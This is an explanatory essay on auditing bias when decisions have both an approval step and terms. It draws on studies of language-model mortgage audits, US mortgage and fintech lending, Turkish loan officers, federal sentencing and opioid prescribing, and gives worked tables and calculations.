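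Approvals and interest rates did not always favour the same group. In a simpler test of the Mistral model, with only a credit score and a race in the prompt, Black applicants with scores below 600 got higher rates than white applicants, but the model was also more confident about approving them. Audits of approvals and of rates would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured. However, the simple prompt was not a reliable guide to results with the full profile. Another model, Command R, charged Black applicants 97 basis points less than white applicants with the simple prompt but 23 more with the full profile.

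Cook and Kazinnik gave the Mistral model pairs of prompts that differed only in race, to find where in the model race affects its answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers, so they could compare the two prompts' lists at each layer. For approvals, the lists differed mostly in the last few layers, while for rates there were also large differences in the early layers. This suggests that race affects the two answers partly through different steps in the model's processing, so correcting one may not correct the other.

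Their correction adds or subtracts a multiple of the race difference from the model's internal numbers. In the simple test, a multiple of −0.04 closed the gap in rates, and +0.08 closed the gap in approval confidence. The researchers derived a separate set of differences for each task, so the opposite signs may not be comparable and don't establish that fixing one decision makes the other worse. They also don't report applying one correction to both tasks. For the simulated applicants, they report only the effect on rates, where the average gap fell by about a third, and by around 70% in the best cases.

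Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3, a Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, rates too low for a ceiling effect to explain their similarity. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, which split almost evenly between favoring the white name and favoring the Black name. Tripathy and Buckmann also measured how strongly the model preferred approval to denial, which can vary even for applicants far from the cutoff, and again found no racial difference. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) does something similar in one of its tasks, calculating an acceptance rate from the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". Both methods can detect differences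 that a yes-or-no answer would hide, without asking about terms.

Gemma still represented race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference between the model's internal representations of Black and white names, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the model's middle layers. This turned nearly all of the 32 approved applications with white names that they tested into denials. Shifting applications with Black names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, applications with Black names were more sensitive to these changes.

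They conclude that testing a model's outputs is not enough. That is reasonable as a warning about what someone could make the model do, but a 40-fold amplification doesn't occur in ordinary use. They also didn't ask the model for an interest rate, so we don't know whether the racial information that had no effect on Gemma's approvals would have affected the rates it set.

### Test answers and salary advice

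In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared several tasks outside lending using the same social groups. They first told four models to answer exam questions as, for example, a woman or a Hispanic person. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in accuracy, fewer than chance would usually produce. They then had models judge, with a yes or no, whether a user's answer was correct. Wherever acceptance rates differed significantly by sex, the models accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones.

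Finally, they had a user ask the models what salary to request in a job negotiation. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, and models often recommended substantially lower salaries to women than to men. The yes-or-no task, by contrast, favoured women.

This fits the idea that bias can be visible in numerical answers but not in simpler ones, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of answer format. The exam questions have right answers and the salary question doesn't, so stereotypes can influence the salary answers more whatever the format. Sorokovikova and colleagues also repeated each salary prompt 30 times but ran the other prompts only once. And the salary advice wasn't tied to a yes-or-no decision, since nobody was deciding whether to hire the user. In a closer comparison, the model would decide both whether to offer someone a job and what to pay them.

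### Newer models

The models in these salary and mortgage experiments are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on pairs of résumés. Only one model favoured white-sounding names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Their measurements did track artificial disparities they planted in the data, so the method could detect a gap. However, they compared ratings with rankings rather than approvals with the terms of those approvals.

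AgentFairBench is the recent test closest to Bowen and colleagues' design. It has models decide on both approval and an interest tier, and it did not produce the pattern that Morla and colleagues had predicted. The older mortgage experiment shows that a model can approve two groups equally and price their loans differently, but how often current models do so is still unknown.

### Loan officers in Turkey

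People can show the same pattern. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) ran an experiment with 334 loan officers and supervisors at a large Turkish bank. They used 100 real applications from small businesses and randomly put a man's or a woman's name on each. Every participant reviewed eight applications and decided whether to approve each one and, if so, whether to require a guarantor, someone who must repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. They earned points towards prizes for approving loans that the real borrowers had repaid and lost points for approving loans that had gone bad.

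The loan officers approved men and women at about the same rate, but they were 26% more likely to require a guarantor when the same application had a woman's name on it. They required one in about 27% of approvals overall, which implies roughly 24% for men and 30% for women. The difference was 15 percentage points in male-dominated industries, with no clear difference on average in female-dominated ones.

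The participants rejected almost 40% of applications, which left plenty of room for a gap in approvals, so the ceiling explanation doesn't work here. The second question, whether to require a guarantor, was also a yes-or-no question, so it wasn't made more sensitive by asking for a number. A guarantor requirement counts as one of the terms because it is a condition attached to an approval.

Differences in risk don't seem to explain the result either. Participants estimated each applicant's chance of repaying and didn't consider women riskier. The extra guarantor requirements were concentrated on loans that the borrowers had repaid. These requirements came mainly from younger and less experienced participants, and from those who more strongly associated business with men in a word association test. Removing the credit score or the written comments from some applications didn't change the bias.

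As with police stops, bias in the approval decisions could distort the comparison of loan terms, for instance if the women whom officers approved had stronger applications than the men. Officers approved women and men at equal rates on the same set of applications, which makes a large distortion unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Requiring a guarantor burdens the borrower, who has to ask a relative or friend to take on the risk. Brock and De Haas cite an experiment in Vietnam in which borrowers were willing to pay up to 9% of their monthly income to hide repayment problems from their guarantor. Some women may not find a guarantor and so would not get the loan despite being approved. Equal approval rates in the experiment could therefore lead to unequal numbers of loans.

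The two decisions could also be substitutes. An officer with vague doubts about a woman in construction might approve her with a guarantor instead of turning her down. If the bank banned guarantor requirements to make its terms fairer, that officer might start rejecting such applicants. The experiment did not test this or cover interest rates, which the bank negotiates later.

### From an audit to a working lender

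An audit can find bias that would not appear when a lender uses the model, or miss bias that would. The result depends heavily on how the researcher signals the applicant's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of the measured bias changed with the signal. The format also matters, since Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list by as much as any demographic effect they measured. Their models also nearly always identified a transparent audit as an audit, so the models might treat real applicants differently.

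Lenders don't normally let a general-purpose language model approve and price mortgages by itself, as both mortgage studies that recorded rates acknowledge. A model might instead summarise an application for an employee, who decides whether to approve it, while separate software sets the rate. Bias in the summary could then affect approvals but not rates, and an auditor would have to test the whole process to find out whether it did.

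Real applicants also differ in ways that identical applications remove by design. Bowen and colleagues gave the baseline model 1,000 real loans with the borrowers' actual credit scores and no mention of race. The model set rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average, but after adjustment for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property, the difference was 5.5 basis points and not significant. If a prompt contains no sign of race, changing the applicant's race leaves it unchanged, so an audit would find a gap of exactly zero and miss the 30 basis points, which matter to anyone who cares about raw disparities.

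Finally, nobody repays an imaginary loan. An audit therefore can't calculate true-positive rates or show how the terms would feed back into later approvals.

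## Observed lending: who is approved and what they pay

Records of real loans show what lenders charged and sometimes whether borrowers repaid, but real applicants differ in much more than race or sex. Most of the evidence on both approval and pricing comes from US mortgages, where lenders deny minority applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Price gaps are less consistent. Asian borrowers pay less than similar white borrowers, although lenders deny Asian applicants more often.

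### Mortgages without default risk

Lenders can usually defend a higher rate by pointing to some risk that the researcher can't see. To avoid this problem, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored companies buy loans from lenders and bear the losses if borrowers default. In return they charge a fee, set by a 72-cell grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the house. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell in the same month, so something other than default risk must explain any difference in their rates.

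A draft from June 2019 sets out the calculation, which uses about 3.6 million 30-year loans from 2009 to 2015:

interest rate = gap × (1 for Black or Latino borrowers, 0 for others) + cell effect + month effect + unexplained part

For home purchase loans, the raw gap was 9.0 basis points, and 7.9 remained after the adjustment. For refinancing, 3.6 remained. On the average loan of $234,000, a gap of 7.9 basis points costs about $185 in the first year. Among borrowers who used the same lender in the same county, the gap was 5.2 basis points for purchase loans and 2.0 for refinancing, so about a third of the adjusted purchase gap came from differences in lender and county.

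Bartlett and colleagues call these gaps discrimination because US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal pricing. A lender could create such gaps without intending to, by charging more in places with few competitors or to people who seem unlikely to compare offers, if those borrowers are more often Black or Latino.

The results for fintech lenders, which take applications online and decide by algorithm, changed between versions of the paper. In a draft from March 2018, fintech and traditional lenders both charged minority borrowers 8 basis points more on purchase loans. By June 2019, the fintech gaps were 5.3 basis points for purchases and 2.0 for refinancing, about 40% below the figures for all lenders. The published article replaced that result. It again found similar gaps at both kinds of lender on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller fintech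 gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The estimated cost to minority borrowers also fell, from $765 million a year in the 2019 draft to over $450 million in the published article.

The 2019 draft also covers rejections, using 13.2 million applications. After adjustment, lenders as a whole rejected Black and Latino applicants 9.6 percentage points more often for purchase loans and 7.3 points more often for refinancing. Fintech lenders had raw gaps of about 5 points that disappeared after adjustment, though in this draft they still charged the groups unequal rates.

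Bartlett and colleagues offer an economic reason for this. Because the guarantee removes the default risk, a lender loses profit by rejecting an eligible applicant but gains profit by overcharging her. Software that maximises profit would stop rejecting eligible applicants but might still overcharge them. If that is right, replacing biased loan officers with an algorithm could close the approval gap without narrowing the price gap much.

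The evidence on rejections is much weaker than the evidence on rates. Bartlett and colleagues had no credit scores for rejected applicants, so they used typical scores in the applicant's census tract, an area of about 1,600 households. If minority applicants tend to have lower scores than their neighbours, the estimates would count part of that difference as discrimination. The researchers describe their rejection results as preliminary.

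### Discount points

The interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront, each costing 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate. They can also accept a higher rate in exchange for cash towards their closing costs. A borrower with little savings may prefer the higher rate, and a researcher who sees only rates could mistake her choice for unfair pricing.

Bhutta and Hizmo raise this objection to Bartlett and colleagues' work in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2020). They studied FHA loans from 2014 and 2015, for which they could see rates, points and fees. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 to 3 basis points higher than similar white borrowers at the same lender, but they paid less in points, which offset the difference. Lenders offered all three groups virtually the same trade-off between points and rates, and fees didn't differ.

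Even so, lenders earned more from the minority borrowers. Loans with high rates and low upfront costs were more profitable regardless of who took them, and minority borrowers took them more often. The extra revenue from Black borrowers averaged 0.08% of the loan, or about $130. An auditor who adjusts for the borrower's choice of loan would find no disparity in treatment here, but one who thinks a lack of savings shouldn't make a loan more profitable would still object.

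Bartlett and colleagues could not observe points, so in their 2019 draft they tested the objection indirectly, in two ways that both depend on guesses about who buys points. They first looked at borrowers who had made a down payment of exactly 20% and had large debts elsewhere, reasoning that these borrowers had no cash left for points. The purchase gap in this group was 8.7 basis points, slightly larger than before. The second test used borrowers who could have made a slightly smaller down payment without moving to a more expensive cell. These borrowers had little reason to accept a higher rate in exchange for cash, but the gap remained.

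*Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* (Zhang and Willen, 2021) compares the menus of loans people were offered instead of the loans they chose.

| | Rate with no points | Rate with one point |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to group A | 6.00% | 5.75% |
| Offers to group B | 6.10% | 5.85% |

Every offer to group B is 10 basis points worse. But if everyone in group A declines to pay points and everyone in group B pays one point, group B has the lower average rate. If both groups had been offered the same menu, these choices would have made group B's average rate 25 basis points lower than group A's, despite equal treatment.

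Zhang and Willen linked mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 to records of the rates lenders had locked in, and used a method that allows the groups to have any mix of preferences. They found that menus differed by race, mostly among relatively creditworthy borrowers with conforming loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. The differences were small. According to the summary in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* (Popick, 2022), Black borrowers would pay an extra 2 basis points to get the options white borrowers had, and Hispanic borrowers would pay an extra 1.5.

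Popick, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, took a third approach with data from 2020. He estimated equations for the rate, points, lender credits and other loan costs together, so that each part of the price could depend on the others. On conventional purchase loans, which have no government insurance, Black borrowers paid interest rates 6.1 basis points higher than similar white borrowers did, and the gap for Hispanic borrowers was 6.4 basis points. Both groups also paid more in points, so points did not offset the higher rates. On FHA loans, the gap in rates was only 2 basis points for Black borrowers and close to zero for Hispanic borrowers.

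That narrows the dispute a lot. Bhutta and Hizmo's finding may well hold for FHA loans but not for conventional ones, where Zhang and Willen also found the clearest differences. Popick's estimates depend on some strong assumptions, for example that credit scores affect rates and points directly but not fees. Unlike Bhutta and Hizmo, he also doesn't compare borrowers at the same lender.

### Denied more often, charged less

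Since 2018, many US mortgage lenders have had to report applicants' credit scores, debts and down payments to regulators, including for the applications they deny. Researchers with access to these records no longer need to rely on neighbourhood averages. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) uses them to measure both approvals and interest rates for the same groups. It covers about 4.1 million applications and 3.8 million interest rates for standard 30-year purchase loans in 2018 and 2019. The table compares each group with non-Hispanic white applicants. The adjusted figures compare people with similar credit scores, debts relative to income, and loans relative to property value.

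| | Denial gap, raw (points) | Denial gap, adjusted | Rate gap, raw (basis points) | Rate gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +8.4 | +3.2 | +17.8 | +0.4 |
| Hispanic | +4.6 | +1.9 | +21.2 | +9.6 |
| Asian | +3.4 | +2.6 | −12.9 | −10.3 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | +4.4 | +1.9 | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | +5.2 | +2.7 | +10.3 | +2.5 |

Even the adjusted denial gaps are large relative to the 5.3% denial rate for white applicants. In *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, Ky and Lim (2022) found similar gaps of 2.9 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.5 for Latino applicants and 2.2 for Asian applicants.

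An auditor who checked only interest rates would have found almost nothing wrong for Black borrowers and concluded that lenders favoured Asian borrowers. In their microfinance study, Agier and Szafarz found equal approval rates for women and men but smaller loans for women, a disparity that an auditor who checked only approvals would have missed.

The result for Asian applicants is also the hardest to attribute to an unrecorded factor. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculated how strongly such a factor would have to be related to both the outcome and the applicant's race to remove each gap, using credit score as the benchmark. For Asian applicants, even a factor three times as strong as credit score would not eliminate either the higher denial rate or the lower interest rate. For Black applicants, a factor as strong as credit score would not remove the denial gap, but one twice as strong would.

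Even among loans with no discount points, Asian borrowers' adjusted rates were 10.2 basis points lower, so buying more points is unlikely to explain their lower rates. A rough calculation suggests that the selection problem described earlier is also an unlikely explanation, even if lenders screened Asian applicants more harshly. If lenders had approved another 2.6% of Asian applicants, the additional people would have made up about 2.8% of the group's borrowers. To raise the group's average rate by 10.3 basis points, they would have had to pay about 3.7 percentage points more than everyone else, which is hard to believe when white borrowers paid around 4.4% in total.

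The same calculation suggests that harsh screening could hide a rate gap for Black borrowers, but probably only a small one. If the extra applicants had paid half a percentage point more than existing borrowers, Black borrowers' average rate would have been about 2 basis points higher.

Popick found a 6.1-basis-point gap for Black borrowers in 2020, while Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found almost none for the two years before. The reason for this difference is less clear, though it may partly be that Popick's model accounts for points and fees. Among the earlier loans without points, the adjusted gap was 2.6 basis points, between the two estimates.

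None of these adjusted gaps proves that lenders discriminated, because the records leave out factors such as savings and job stability. Popick also cites research that links part of the denial gap to incomplete or unverified applications.

### When the higher rate is the better deal

Another test compares how much the lender earned on loans to each group. Unlike a comparison of rates, adjusted or not, it accounts for what happens after the loan is made. If a lender prices risk accurately and wants the same return from everyone, its loans should be equally profitable across groups. Higher profits on one group's loans suggest that the lender overcharged that group relative to its risk.

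This can reverse the verdict of a rate comparison. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 and recovers nothing from people who default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 19% | 20% |
| Default rate | 8% | 10% |
| Lender's return | 9.5% | 8.0% |

The return for group A is 0.92 × 1.19 − 1, or about 9.5%, and for group B it is 0.90 × 1.20 − 1, or 8%. Group B pays a higher rate, but the lender would need to charge group B about 21.6% to earn the same return as from group A, so group B got the better deal by the profit test.

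In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the original loan.

| Borrowers | Average rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
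|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

A comparison of average rates would show a problem for Black borrowers, who paid 80 basis points more than white borrowers, but not for women, who paid almost the same as men. The profit test shows a problem for women but not for Black borrowers, because the lender earned more from women than from men and less from Black borrowers than from white borrowers.

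The platform's model does not use race or sex, so two applicants with identical data get the same rate. An audit that adjusted for everything the model uses would therefore produce a third result, no disparity. Which of the three results counts as fair depends on whether a group's extra risk, beyond what the application data capture, should affect what its members pay.

Coots and colleagues considered several other explanations for the profit gaps. The lender's target returns were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, the groups that turned out less profitable, so a desire for higher returns on riskier loans would not explain the gaps. They could not get the platform's risk score, so they trained a model on the same inputs. The model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and overestimated them for women. The platform's prices are consistent with this, since at any given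 interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men.

The profit test can also mislead. If high rates cause defaults, they reduce the lender's profit, so a group that was overcharged could look as if it got a bargain. That probably didn't happen here, because 80 basis points add only about $3.50 to the monthly payment on an average loan to a Black borrower, which seems too little to explain the gap in defaults. A more practical problem is that the platform had to infer race from names and addresses, and mistakes would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

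Coots and colleagues suggest that these profit gaps could amount to disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's April 2026 rule has since ended disparate-impact liability under the Act.

### What the application data add

Profits can't show whether the approvals were fair. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would earn equal returns across groups, so it would pass a test based on profits. Coots and colleagues had separate data on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including denied ones, but they do not report how often the platform approved each group. The audit therefore doesn't show whether there was an approval gap alongside the pricing gaps.

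The researchers used these data partly to check whether Black borrowers and men were less profitable because they shopped around and accepted only good deals. Only about 15% of approved applicants accepted their offer. The researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if everyone had taken the first loan offered, and the same groups were still less profitable in that estimate.

They also estimated what would happen if the platform used a risk model that included race and sex. Such a model would predict defaults accurately for every group, though US law does not allow lenders to use one.

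| | Change in approval rate (points) | Change in average rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | about +1 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |

Pricing would become fairer by the profit test. But Black applicants would get fewer approvals and pay higher rates, so by raw measures they would be worse off on both decisions. The two decisions change together here because one score determines both. This projection doesn't account for how applicants or competing lenders might react.

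### Do the two gaps move together?

Without a change like that to observe, researchers can check whether the groups, types of loan or lenders with large approval gaps also tend to have large price gaps. Across the five minority groups in Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's data, the correlation is about 0.6 for the raw gaps and −0.2 for the adjusted ones. Five groups are far too few to put much weight on either number. Still, the difference makes sense, because low credit scores lead to both denials and high rates, so raw gaps can rise and fall together without either decision affecting the other.

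The figures below are Popick's results for different types of loan. All are adjusted gaps relative to white applicants or borrowers, and the costs combine interest, points, credits and fees on a $200,000 loan.

| | Black: denial gap (points) | Black: extra cost | Hispanic: denial gap (points) | Hispanic: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional purchase | 1.9 | $1,583 | 1.3 | $1,725 |
| FHA purchase | 4.4 | $541 | 3.0 | $26 |
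| Refinancing, no cash taken out | 2.8 | $1,211 | 1.7 | $394 |
| Refinancing, cash taken out | 3.3 | $1,909 | 1.8 | $549 |

For purchase loans, FHA loans have the larger denial gaps but much smaller price gaps. For refinancing, the type of loan with the larger denial gap also has the larger price gap.

Results by credit score are also mixed. Among Black applicants for conventional purchase loans, the denial gap was widest, at 4.8 percentage points, for scores from 620 to 659. Popick found no significant gap in interest rates in that range. Above 740, the denial gap was 1.3 percentage points, but Black borrowers paid interest rates 4.8 basis points higher. Harsher screening of Black applicants could be hiding a rate gap at lower scores. But among Hispanic applicants, both gaps mostly shrank as scores rose, so this explanation doesn't fit both groups.

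Some of the connection between approval and pricing comes from differences between lenders. When Lewis-Faupel and Tenev compared applicants at the same lender, the adjusted rate gap for Hispanic borrowers fell from 9.6 to 2.0 basis points, and the denial gap fell from 1.9 to 1.6 percentage points. Hispanic applicants seem to go more often to lenders that charge more and have slightly higher denial rates. Even if each of those lenders treated its own applicants equally, the market as a whole would still have both gaps.

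The comparison between fintech and traditional lenders is the closest evidence on what happens when the way of deciding changes. In Bartlett and colleagues' 2019 draft, fintech lenders had smaller gaps in both rejections and rates. Automation may have narrowed both gaps, but the lenders also had different customers. Automation could also narrow both gaps without one improvement causing the other. In the published version, fintech lenders' rate gap was no longer smaller for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans.

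## Observed decisions in courts and medicine

In US federal courts, judges are less likely to give Black men probation than white men, but the prison terms they give the two groups differ by only a few percent. In opioid prescribing, by contrast, Black and white patients are about equally likely to get the drugs, but white patients get much larger doses. A smaller dose can be better or worse for the patient, so it is harder to say which group is worse off than it is with sentencing.

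### Prison or probation

A federal judge chooses between prison and probation (supervision in the community), then sets the length of any prison sentence. The terms here come with the unfavourable decision, unlike in lending, where they come with approval.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's first four reports on demographic differences in sentencing covered the length of sentences. For its fifth, the Commission (2023) analysed whether people were imprisoned separately from how long their prison terms were, using data on more than 300,000 people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It adjusted the results for the personal and offence characteristics it had on record.

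| | Length, all sentences | Likelihood of probation | Length, prison terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, relative to white men | +13.4% | −23.4% | +4.7% |
| Hispanic men, relative to white men | +11.2% | −26.6% | +1.9% |
| Black women, relative to white women | – | −11.2% | no significant difference |
| Hispanic women, relative to white women | +27.8% | −29.7% | −5.9% |
| Women, relative to men | −29.2% | +39.6% | −11.3% |

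The second and third columns show a large gap in who avoids prison and a smaller one in the length of prison terms. The Commission concludes that the overall differences come largely from the decision whether to imprison. A reader who saw only the first column might think that judges send Black men to prison for much longer.

Among people who went to prison, the gap between Black and white men was widest for short sentences. Black men's sentences were 6.8% longer than white men's among sentences of up to 18 months, 1.3% longer between 18 months and five years, and about 1% shorter above five years. These figures probably understate the differences, because the Commission grouped people by the sentence they received. If bias lengthens a man's sentence from 17 months to 20, his sentence moves into the next group, where it is among the shortest.

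### How much probation counts

The 13.4% gap covers probation and prison together, so it depends on how many months a probation sentence counts for. The Commission's summary of its findings doesn't give that number, but the Commission can't simply have counted probation as zero and compared average months. If it had, about 26% of white men would have had to receive probation to produce the 13.4% gap, and about 55% of white women to produce the gap for Hispanic women, by the equation for the amount per applicant with prison in place of approval. Only 6% of people in the whole sample avoided prison.

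Researchers usually estimate percentage gaps in sentence length from its logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so they have to assign probation a small positive length, and their choice can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose 10% of white men and 7.7% of Black men get probation, and everyone else gets 40 months in prison. Black men's sentences are an estimated 9% longer if probation counts as one month and 15% longer if it counts as a tenth of a month, although in both cases every prisoner serves the same term.

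Counting total time in prison could reverse the conclusion that the first decision matters most. Suppose there are 1,000 men in each group, the probation rates are the same as before, and Black prisoners' terms are 4.7% longer than 40 months. There are 23 more Black prisoners than white ones, and if each of those 23 serves a year, that adds 276 months. The longer terms add about 1.9 months for each of 923 prisoners, or more than 1,700 months in total. But going to prison at all can make someone lose a job or a home, which two more months at the end of a long sentence probably won't. So it seems reasonable to give the first decision extra weight, but that is a judgement about harm, and a percentage that depends on how someone coded probation is a poor basis for it.

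### Shorter prison terms for Hispanic women

Hispanic women were much less likely than white women to get probation, but those who went to prison got shorter terms than white women did. An auditor who looked only at prison terms would conclude that the courts favoured Hispanic women.

As with the police stops, the harsher first decision may have lowered the average sentence by sending more Hispanic women to prison for minor offences. Suppose 20% of white women get probation and the rate for Hispanic women is 29.7% lower, or about 14%. The additional women in prison would then make up about 7% of all Hispanic women there. If they served 12 months and everyone else served 40, they would reduce the group's average by about 5%, which is most of the 5.9% difference. The Commission's adjustments should remove some of this effect, but only to the extent that its records show how serious each case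 was.

The same reasoning suggests that the 4.7% gap for Black men is too low.

### Decisions before the sentence

A judge sentences people whom the police have arrested and prosecutors have charged. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's announcement of the report, the commission's chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, acknowledged that the lack of data on decisions by police, prosecutors and others limits what the report can explain. The records also leave out some of the defendants' relevant history.

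Gaps in court data could bias estimates of sentencing discrimination in either direction. An unrecorded history of violence might justify a sentence that looks discriminatory. But if prosecutors bring more serious charges against Black defendants for the same conduct, adjusting for the charge hides that discrimination.

*Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) found that Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months, leaving an adjusted disparity of about two months. The study also found unexplained differences in 14 individual court districts, which could come from judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers.

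More recent work has looked at correcting prison terms after sentencing. Weiss (2026), in *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, argues that laws allowing courts to reduce individual sentences can shrink disparities that prosecutors and legislatures created, even though judges vary in how they apply these laws. Such reductions would change how long people stay in prison but not who was sent there. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, its public data tool now includes race, gender, citizenship and education. This makes raw comparisons easier.

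### Similar access to opioids, different doses

In a 2021 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Nancy Morden and colleagues compared whether Black and white patients received opioids and how much they received. They used 2016 and 2017 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme, for patients aged 18 to 64, who mostly qualify through a disability. The main analysis covered 310 health systems with substantial numbers of both groups, and about 897,000 patient-years.

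| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Filled any opioid prescription in the year | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Average annual dose (morphine milligram equivalents) | 5,190 | 8,082 |

The gap in receiving any opioid was 2 percentage points, while the average dose was 36% lower for Black patients. Doses were measured in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with the same strength. If the averages include patients who received no opioids, the average dose among recipients was still about 33% lower for Black patients.

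These are raw figures, but the pattern was much the same after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and compared people within the same health system. White patients got higher average doses in 91% of the systems, and at least 15% higher in three quarters of them. Medical Xpress' *Study explores race inequity in opioid prescribing among US health systems* (2021) explains that little of this difference came from Black patients going to lower-quality health systems, which is often why they get worse care. By contrast, most of the rate gap for Hispanic mortgage borrowers disappeared when researchers compared people at the same lender.

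The annual dose also combines several decisions. Someone who takes 30 MME a day for two months receives 1,800 in the year, and someone who takes the same daily dose all year receives 10,950. So part of the gap in "terms" could come from repeated yes-or-no decisions about whether to renew a prescription.

Other studies broadly support the finding that rates of access are similar, though results vary by setting. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* found that 15.6% of Black patients and 14.5% of white patients received an opioid in US office visits for pain between 1999 and 2019, a difference that was not significant. Oliorah and Sansgiry (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities Associated With the Use of Opioids*, report that Black patients with chronic pain had 30% lower odds of using opioids after adjustment. But their table implies a slightly higher raw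 rate for Black patients (6.6% against 5.3%), and one of their confidence intervals does not contain its estimate, so I would give that result little weight.

Opioid doses have differed by race in some groups of patients but not in others. *Opioid utilization after orthopaedic trauma hospitalization among Medicaid-insured adults* found that, among patients who used opioids, doses were about 10% lower for Black patients and 16% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. But *Trends in opioid prescribing after shoulder arthroplasty in an integrated health system* found no significant racial differences in daily dose after shoulder replacements. Any differences between groups didn't change as the health system cut back on opioids, so the cutbacks probably don't explain the similar doses.

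### Differences in illness

Morden and colleagues had insurance claims, not detailed clinical records, so they could not tell whether each patient's dose was appropriate. Biesboer, Al Tannir and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at one of the few health systems in that data where Black patients received more opioids. They examined 17,105 Medicare patients in Wisconsin with opioid prescriptions and adjusted for the patients' illnesses in two ways.

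| Black patients relative to white patients | Prescriptions | Dose (MME) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +1.43 | +5.0 |
| Adjusted for age, sex and number of illnesses | +0.67 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Adjusted for age, sex and specific illnesses | +0.08 (not significant) | −0.9 (not significant) |

Sickle cell disease, which can be extremely painful, had the strongest link to prescriptions. It affected 4.8% of the Black patients but almost none of the white patients, which left hardly anyone to compare them with. A diagnosis of drug abuse also predicted more prescriptions, but adjusting for it is questionable because past opioid prescriptions may have contributed to the diagnosis. Hispanic patients' doses were close to white patients' doses before adjustment but 4.4 MME lower after it.

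Adjustment can also reverse a gap. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* covers 13,058 hospital stays. Before adjustment, Black patients received more opioids per day on average than white patients, 81 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) compared with 58. After adjustment, they received less, 83 MME compared with 128.

### Whether a lower dose is worse

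Neither a higher nor a lower opioid dose is always better for the patient, whereas a borrower is better off with a lower interest rate and a defendant with a shorter sentence, other things being equal. According to *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, long-term opioid use may do little for moderate to severe chronic pain in patients without cancer. The risk of a fatal overdose is about twice as high at 50 to 99 MME a day as below 20, and up to nine times as high at 100 or more.

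Suppose white patients with some condition get 50 MME a day and Black patients get 20. If the best dose is 25, Black patients get slightly too little and white patients get twice what they need. If the best dose is 45, white patients get close to the right amount and Black patients get less than half of it. The treatment disparity is 30 MME in both cases, but a different group is worse off. To tell which group that is, an auditor needs a standard of benefit, which is a way to judge how much each dose helps or harms a given kind of patient.

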